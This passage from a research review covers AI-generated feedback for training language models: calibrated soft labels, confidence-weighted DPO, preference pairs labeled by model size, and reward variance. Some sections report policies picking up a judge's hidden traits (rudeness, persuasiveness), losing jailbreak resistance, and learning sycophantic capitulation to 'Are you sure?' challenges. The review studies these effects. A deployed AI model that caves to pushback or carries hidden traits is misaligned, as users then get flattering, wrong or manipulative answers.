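Later studies disputed how general the effect is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that smoothed teachers didn't harm students and that more accurate teachers produced better students. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) traced the conflict to temperature. Distilling from a smoothed teacher became ineffective at higher temperatures, so the paper recommends a low one. Soft preference labels normally use a temperature of 1, where this problem should be smaller.

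A labeler's confidence is useful only if it is higher on clear pairs than on close ones, so good average calibration is not enough. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78% of pairs. If it had given its choice a probability of 0.78 every time, its confidence would have been perfectly calibrated, but its labels would have given the reward model no more information about any particular pair than its choices alone.

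### Reasoning before the verdict

Many labelers write out their reasoning before they choose, which can remove most of the uncertainty from a soft label. Once the reasoning favors one answer, the labeler usually gives that answer a probability near 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average standard deviation of two judges' verdicts on RewardBench, with verdicts scaled from 0 to 1.

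| Judge and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating one answer | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating one answer | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The spread of a judge's probabilities across ratings contains useful information. Suppose a judge gives summary A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives summary B an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.8. When the judges rated without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. The average ratings picked the better answer in about 70% of those ties. Across all settings, the average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

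When the judges gave scores and the researchers averaged them, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Results were mixed when the judges chose directly between two answers. Without reasoning first, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the MT-Bench conversations, while GPT-4o rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers takes a more powerful judge. For a small judge, the benefit of reasoning may outweigh the loss of uncertainty in its judgments. These figures measure agreement with benchmark labels, not the quality of a policy trained on the judgments.

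Anthropic had run into the same problem in its first experiments with AI labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model was given a conversation, two answers and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. When the model labeled without reasoning first, these probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and training on them gave much better results than training only on which answer it chose. When it reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated.

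The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. *Constitutional AI* describes these improvements as qualitative and gives no scores for them.

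Clamping a confident label to 0.6 lowers its target gap to 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 0.99. Clamping doesn't restore the lost uncertainty, because if nearly every label starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends at 0.4 or 0.6, whether the pair was close or clear. This is almost the same as very strong label smoothing. Clamping may also have changed the balance between two goals, because the same reward model learned helpfulness from human labels, which the researchers didn't clamp.

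Limiting the reward gap within each pair also doesn't limit the policy's total reward. If one answer scores 0.41 above a second, and the second scores 0.41 above a third, the first and third differ by 0.82, and the policy may find answers that score higher than all three. Policies trained for too long still became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

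A developer could recover real uncertainty by having the labeler reason several times about each pair. If the labeler picked summary A in seven of ten attempts, the label would be 0.7, but this would take ten times the compute. Lee and colleagues got some of this benefit by averaging the results from both orders of the summaries.

### Giving confident labels more weight

Confidence can also help in DPO, which normally ignores it. Because the labelers that Afzali and colleagues trained on human preferences gained little from extra size, the researchers used small ones and relied on their confidence to decide how much each pair should count. If the labeler scores the winner $s_w$ and the loser $s_l$, the pair's loss is multiplied by

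$$C=2\big(\sigma(s_w-s_l)-0.5\big)$$

If the labeler gives the winner a probability of $p$, the pair has a weight of $2p-1$. A pair at 0.6 has a weight of 0.2, and one at 0.95 has a weight of 0.9. Random mistakes shrink the training signal by this same factor, so if the labeler is right as often as its confidence implies, each pair counts in proportion to the signal it should provide.

When pairs are equally noisy, this weighting gives the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio. If half the labels are at 0.6 and half at 0.95, weighting them would help as much as having about 40% more pairs.

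The method is closely related to training on soft labels. When the two scores are equal, a weighted choice pushes the gap by $0.5\,C$, which equals $p-0.5$, the same push a soft label gives. Later the two diverge, because a soft label stops pushing once the gap is right, while the weighted choice keeps widening it.

A gold reward model compared each policy's answers with a baseline's. Averaged over four policies, the share of answers it preferred to the baseline's was 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points higher with weighted labels than with Tao and Li's unweighted method, and 3.0 to 5.8 points higher than with human labels. Part of the gain over Tao and Li's method came from better labels, because Afzali and colleagues trained their labelers differently. On HH-RLHF, their version of OPT-125M matched human preferences on 63.8% of pairs, compared with 52.1% for Tao and Li's version.

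A comparison of weighting formulas better isolates the effect of the weighting. With Qwen models, weighting by $p$, which ranges only from 0.5 to 1, gave an average score of 69.4%. Weighting by $2p-1$, which gives uncertain pairs almost no weight, gave 72.7%. For the largest Qwen policy, though, the full method scored slightly lower on HH-RLHF than Tao and Li's, at 80.6% against 81.4%. All these results come from single runs.

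Discarding uncertain pairs also worked. OPT-1.3B scored 70.0% on average when it trained on the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels, 66.7% with all the pairs and 65.7% with human labels. Small labelers make many of their mistakes on close pairs, so discarding probably removed mostly noise. Afzali and colleagues report that weighting beats discarding, by 72.3% to 68.5%, but this is uncertain because their baselines differ. With human labels from HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B scores 64.4% in the discarding experiment and 71.5% in the main comparison, although the setup appears to be the same.

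*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) supports this approach more generally, recommending that a student's trust in its teacher vary with the conditions. But confidence is a poor guide to a labeler's systematic mistakes. A labeler that favors long summaries will be most confident when one summary is much longer, so weighting by confidence would strengthen the bias.

### Traits hidden in a judge's scores

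Scores can also carry preferences unrelated to the quality of an answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a policy could pick up a judge's favorite animal from scores alone. The policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The judge was a copy of the policy's original model, either prompted to love an animal, such as elephants, or fine-tuned to prefer it.

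Each list's score was the log-probability that the judge would write that list itself. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared eight lists for each prompt and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers paired each training run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they measured how strongly each trained model favored one animal's name over the other in response to questions about its preferences.

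The experiment tested 48 combinations of two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because the policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the policy moved toward its judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be due to chance. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold.

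The effects were small. In these 18 combinations, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed between the twins by about 2% to 18%. In the 12 combinations where the researchers sampled full answers, the policy's choice of animal shifted in only two, and the evidence for those shifts was weak after correction for multiple tests.

To find the cause, Kim and Choi gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores in two of the combinations. The policies changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared. Replacing the scores with ranks from worst to best didn't detectably reduce the transfer. The ranking alone was enough to pass on the trait, so hiding the judge's confidence wouldn't block it.

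Replacing the judge with another model did weaken the transfer. With a similarly small judge from the other model family, the researchers found no reliable transfer in any of the 46 combinations, and the pooled effect was clearly smaller than with a copy of the policy's own model. Both judges were small, so size can't explain the difference. The researchers also found no reliable transfer in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters. Some of these judges came from the policy's own family, so belonging to the same family was evidently not enough to produce reliable transfer.

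The favorite animal also affected the other judges' scores, but on different lists. Across the same lists, the animal's effect on another judge's scores correlated at most 0.12 with its effect on the scores of the policy's own model. The trait passes on only if the judge favors lists that also shift the policy's preference when they become more likely. A judge that shares the policy's origin is more likely to favor such lists. Developers who let a policy judge its own answers, as DeepSeek does, use a judge of this kind, although DeepSeek's scores come from rubrics rather than log-probabilities.

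Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Seven of the twelve combinations showed a reliable effect at some point in training. By the end, four policies had moved toward the judge's trait and two away from it. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the policy's implied choices between descriptions of itself moved toward the judge's trait, by at most one percentage point.

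The researchers propose checking a judge before training. The judge scores the same set of the policy's answers twice, once when prompted with a trait and once when prompted with its opposite. A developer can then test whether the difference in scores favors answers that would move the policy toward the trait. In the twelve combinations, this check identified three with no transfer and predicted the initial direction of the other nine. It didn't predict that the policy would end up moving away from the judge's trait in two combinations, because the relation between the scores and the policy's preference changed during training.

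## Preference pairs labelled by model size alone

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used no labeler in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, whereas even the smallest labelers in the earlier experiments compared the answers. They had two small models answer the same prompts, always marked the larger model's answer as better, and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the pairs with DPO. The policy scored about as well as one trained on answers from much stronger models with labels from GPT-4o.

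The recipe they simplified comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Tülu 3*. Four models from a large pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one. The ratings cost roughly $10,000 for about 270,000 prompts.

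Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and starting policy, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. They now took all the chosen answers from a single model of at most 3 billion parameters, and all the rejected ones from the next smaller model in its family. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

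| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | various | 63.0 |

The best pair raised the policy by six points, although the model that wrote the chosen answers was barely better than the policy. Its 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data means little, because both teams reported the best of five random seeds. Even chosen answers from a model 11.4 points weaker than the policy improved it by 2.1 points.

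In one pair from the best dataset, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are absent. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculates that 4 cupcakes are left. The 1.5-billion-parameter model leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail or explains an answer that the smaller one only states.

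### Learning from a difference

Geng and colleagues argue that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could have written a better answer than either. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Before training, their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
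|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model's answers more like the ones it was trained on. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, eventually turning almost every word into a heading. The controls rule out a general effect of DPO, since reversing the pairs had the opposite effect and pairs with no difference changed almost nothing.

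A second experiment tested overall quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no chosen answer was better than it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and training the model only to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These changes are small but in the predicted directions.

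### What GPT-4o's labels added

The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, and the size rule then mislabels the pair. To measure the effect of these errors, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset using Tülu 3's rating method. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs. The answers and the starting policy stayed the same, so this is a direct test of what a capable labeler adds.

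| Benchmark | Before training | Size rule | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |

The two policies' averages are nearly equal because two larger differences mostly cancel out. On the other seven benchmarks, the policies scored within 1.3 points of each other. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, the policy trained with the size rule scored 6.2 points higher. The researchers think this is because GPT-4o favors long answers. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 more characters per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Without AlpacaEval 2, the averages are 66.1 for the size rule and 66.2 for GPT-4o's labels.

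On TruthfulQA, however, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o's labels added 4.7 points even though they changed only a fifth of the pairs. One likely reason is that GPT-4o rates honesty and truthfulness separately in Tülu 3's method, while the size rule rewards truthfulness only to the extent that larger models are more truthful. But the original Tülu 3 data, which also has GPT-4o's labels, brought the policy's score only to 56.1. A labeler that checks for truthfulness may therefore help only if the pairs contain suitable differences.

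Lambert and colleagues had compared labelers more directly while developing Tülu 3. They had five models label the same answers to 10,000 prompts, then trained a separate policy on each set of labels.

| Labeler | Average of 12 scores | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 56.1 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 57.2 | 56.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.7 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
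| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 55.4 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 56.6 | 55.5 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

The two Llama models give the cleanest comparison of size. Using the larger one, which has almost six times as many parameters, raised the average by 0.6 points, and about two-fifths of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. But even the smaller labeler, with 70 billion parameters, was capable, so the comparison can't show how a labeler of 1 or 3 billion parameters would have done. Lambert's team chose GPT-4o mainly because it was convenient, fast and cheap.

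### Safety can move the other way

Geng and colleagues tested safety separately from the 11 benchmarks. Three tests measured how often a policy refused unsafe requests, and three measured how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Higher scores are better. The last column gives the jailbreak scores of the models that wrote the chosen and the rejected answers.

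| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Resistance of the two answer-writing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 96.1 | 89.2 | 71.1 and 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 96.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 and 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 96.3 | 74.7 | 57.6 and 71.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | various |

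Refusal hardly changed, but the policy trained on the pair with the best benchmark average lost 15 points of jailbreak resistance. The researchers suggest that the size rule favoured the wrong model here, because the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. But this can't be the whole explanation. The larger Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one, yet the policy trained on that pair still lost eight points. Training on the Tülu 3 data also harmed safety, so the researchers suspect that the prompts shared by all the datasets contained too few useful differences in safety.

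### How large the difference has to be

To find out how much the quality delta matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a 5-point scale. The quality delta of a dataset was the difference between its two models' average ratings.

The policy's benchmark average rose with the quality delta up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. The Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. Its chosen answers were rated 4.44 on average, compared with 3.98 for those of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but both datasets had deltas above 0.55.

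This could explain why GPT-4o's labels added so little to the average. Reversing the pairs in which the smaller model did better would increase the quality delta, but the delta was already large enough. Tao and Li's results have a similar explanation, since their smallest labeler kept most of the quality delta even though it often disagreed with people. A labeler's skill should matter more when the two answers are close in quality. They often are when one policy writes both, and the size rule can't label those pairs because both answers come from the same model.

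A positive delta did not guarantee improvement. When the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, training made the policy worse. The policy also became less likely to write either kind of answer. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$. If they fall from zero to −1 and −4, the gap grows to 3 and the loss falls, but the policy is only 0.37 times as likely as before to write the chosen answer. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy then unlearns good behavior.

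The quality of the chosen answers mattered much less for DPO than for imitation. With DPO, better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, and added little after that. Imitation helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the gain kept growing with that model's size, up to 72 billion parameters. The results showed no sign of the capacity gap found in some distillation studies. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat imitation of the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy had already imitated answers from people and from GPT-4o, so it may have had less to gain from more imitation.

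### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a difference works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each example is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a flat boundary separates the examples whose correct answer is "yes" from those where it is "no". Each model is represented by an arrow of length 1 at right angles to its own version of the boundary. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the arrow for the true boundary. The model is always right at 0°, right 80% of the time at 36°, and right half the time at 90°.

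Two teachers, one more accurate than the other, answer every example, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answer. When the teachers agree, the update toward one answer cancels the update away from the other, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, these move the student's arrow in the direction

$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ is the arrow of the better teacher, whose answers are the chosen ones, and $\theta_r$ is the arrow of the weaker teacher. Each arrow has a part that points along the true arrow, with length $\alpha$, and an error part $e$ at right angles to it. The better teacher has the larger $\alpha$, so $v$ always points partly toward the truth, even if both teachers are poor. It also contains the difference between their errors. The student improves at first if

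$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The subscript 0 stands for the student. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

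When $d$ is large, randomly chosen errors are almost always nearly unrelated, so most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, at least 90% of random pairs satisfy it once $d$ is above 2,000.

The condition fails when the better teacher shares too many of the student's errors and the weaker teacher doesn't. Preferring the better teacher then reinforces those errors. In the same example, if the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, a correlation above about 0.25 between the better teacher's errors and the student's makes the student worse. This is a concern for language models because they learn from much of the same text and are unlikely to make unrelated errors. Errors common to both teachers are less of a problem, because they largely cancel out in $v$.

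Training also has to stop in time. If none of the errors are related, the student in the example peaks at 80.2% and would eventually fall to about 57%, because its arrow would end up pointing along $v$. If the two teachers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the peak would be 81.6%, so pairing models from one family may help. The theorem explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but gains this small can't account for the six points in the main experiment.

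### Learning to recognize the larger model

A policy can also learn differences that have nothing to do with quality, as the bold headings showed. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, every habit that separates the two models helps to predict the label. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't decide the matter, would pick the chosen answer with an accuracy of

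$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this pattern.

The researchers replaced the answers in a preference dataset, which came from many models and were labelled by an AI judge, with pairs labelled by model size alone. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter policy, by 4.80 points on four benchmarks. Training on the size-labelled pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. When the pairs came from Qwen3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family differed little in length but still gave poor results. On mathematics problems, formatting alone separated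 the chosen from the rejected answers fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

This conflicts with a test by Geng and colleagues, in which preference pairs labelled by model size alone raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the judged OLMo 2 data did (54.8). The choice of models may explain the conflict. Geng's team used two Qwen2.5 models, a pairing that Curci and colleagues didn't test. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the policy couldn't succeed just by writing more.

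Their comparison also changed both the labeler and the models that wrote the answers. To separate the two, they drew answers from nine models and labeled each pair by the models' benchmark results, still without a judge. They couldn't label by size because it is a poor guide to performance across model families. Gemma-2-2B, for example, outperforms Qwen1.5-4B with half the parameters. The nine-model data worked better than the average single pair of models for three of four policies, and the gain for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. That was still well below the gain from the judged data, so using more models explains only part of the difference.

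### Later use at Ai2

Ai2 used the size rule for its next generation of models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that further training on answers from Qwen3-32B made Ai2's reasoning model worse. Ai2 then used the same kind of answers as the chosen half of preference pairs, with answers from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected half, on up to 200,000 prompts. There were also too few open reasoning models to build the varied pool that Tülu 3's method needs.

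After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved on 11 of 17 scores. It rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It lost two points each on MATH and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions.

For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, Ai2 kept the judge and combined the two methods. *Olmo 3* describes their gains as complementary. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on this work, Geng and Lambert (2026) explain that the team also added weak models to the pool for the judged pairs and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Both changes widen the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The team also ran into problems that the original research hadn't studied. Some models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and some seemed to hallucinate more despite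 better scores on hallucination tests, a mismatch the team traced to length bias.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, later found another side effect. They asked Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

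| Preference data | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 12% |
| Full Olmo 3 mixture | 32% |
| Size-rule pairs only | 35% |
| Size-rule pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Pairs labeled by GPT-4.1 alone produced less than half the increase of the full mixture. The problem probably comes from Qwen3-32B, which gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies. The result also held for Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model. Its original judged data had slightly reduced how often it gave in, while size-rule pairs more than doubled it.

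The pairs contain almost no examples of giving in to a user. When exactly one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues conclude that the policy picks up the trait from slight differences spread across the dataset. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. The judged pairs may have been safer because they came from 23 models that behave differently. If GPT-4.1 had instead relabeled the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, it would probably have chosen the larger model's answer in most of them, and the policy would have learned much the same trait.

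## Accurate reward models that teach slowly, and small judges that teach well

In DPO, the policy learns from preference pairs, so the feedback provider only has to pick the better answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from scores, and the gaps between them matter as well as their order. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train the policy very slowly because its scores are too close together. A more capable feedback provider may therefore improve the ranking without improving the policy, at least within a normal training run.

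### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model that scores two answers 0.90 and 0.91 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.1 and 0.9.

Reward variance measures the distance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

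where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly count. The same reward model can therefore have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. If it scores every weak essay near zero and only excellent ones higher, it has almost no variance for a policy that writes only weak essays.

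Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred but adds no information. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

### Why close scores slow training down

The usual algorithms for this kind of training are policy gradient methods, which repeatedly change the policy in the direction that raises the average score fastest. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer and turns these numbers into probabilities as a classifier does with its logits. The average score then responds to $\theta_y$ at the rate

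$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)$$

An answer contributes to learning only if the policy is reasonably likely to write it and its score differs from the average. When all the likely answers have nearly the same score, they contribute little because their scores are close to the average, and the other answers contribute little because the policy rarely writes them. The norm of the whole gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores across the policy's answers.

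A gradient that starts small might still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. Their first theorem turns this into a minimum training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training needs at least

$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

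The variance is measured under the starting policy $\pi_0$ and averaged over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and the policy's network. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to a rise in any reward, including the true quality of the answers. It is only a lower limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

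### A reward model that is nearly always wrong

In their second theorem, Razin and colleagues show that for any starting policy, they can construct a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality takes arbitrarily long to rise, and a nearly always wrong one under which it rises quickly.

The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer much higher than the rest and ranks the rest backwards. With $N$ possible answers, the favored one appears in $N-1$ of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the accuracy is at most $2/N$, or 0.2% for a thousand answers. The policy still learns to write the good answer, but the time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)$, its initial probability of writing that answer, so it must already write it now and then.

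A related theorem shows that a reward model that teaches one policy quickly can teach another slowly. Two reward models can each give their highest score to a different good answer. A policy that never writes the first model's top answer gets almost constant scores from that model but learns quickly from the other. For a second policy of the same initial quality, the reverse can be true.

These proofs simplify real training. They assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, while real algorithms estimate gradients from a few sampled answers. The theorems that compare reward models also assume the one-number-per-answer policy, in which making one answer more likely has no effect on similar answers to other prompts. All of the proofs concern policy gradients, so they don't directly explain results from DPO, such as Tao and Li's. If a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best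 of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

Nor do the theorems make accuracy a fault. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly.

### Two judges and four answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and two judges score them.

| Answer, from worst to best | Judge A | Judge B |
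|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.05 |

Judge A ranks the four answers perfectly, and judge B swaps the middle two. B's scores have 400 times the variance of A's. The minimum training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about 7.4 times as long with A. The actual difference in training speed can be larger. If the true qualities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the first small update with B raises the average true quality 16 times as much as with A.

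Close scores also affect where training with a KL penalty ends up. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that maximizes the standard objective would write the best answer 29% of the time under judge A, barely more than the 25% it started with, and 86% of the time under judge B.

### What dividing by the spread repairs

Much current training uses GRPO, the algorithm from Kim and Choi's experiment, which rescales the scores within each group of answers:

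$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The four values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for judge A, and −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34 for judge B. Both sets now have the same spread, and judge A is now the better teacher because B's swap makes its first update only 80% as useful. GRPO would solve the problem of close scores if it were purely a matter of scale.

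Normalizing rewards within a group can't separate tied scores. Suppose two judges must score each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. Judge A gives every answer a 9, so the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Judge B gives the answers 2, 6, 4 and 8, and loses no information to ties.

Noise is the other difficulty. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, judge A reverses any two neighboring answers about 36% of the time, while judge B almost never changes its order. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges A's errors along with its real distinctions. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all scores by a constant similarly amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, this scaling didn't change the trends they had found. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training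 reward models to leave larger gaps between scores, but they hadn't established how best to raise the variance.

### Training with reward models of different accuracy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters on everyday prompts. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human preferences. They labeled pairs of answers with ArmoRM and trained five new reward models on the labels. The five differed only in how many of the pairs came from the policy's own answers instead of an existing dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

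| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
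| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

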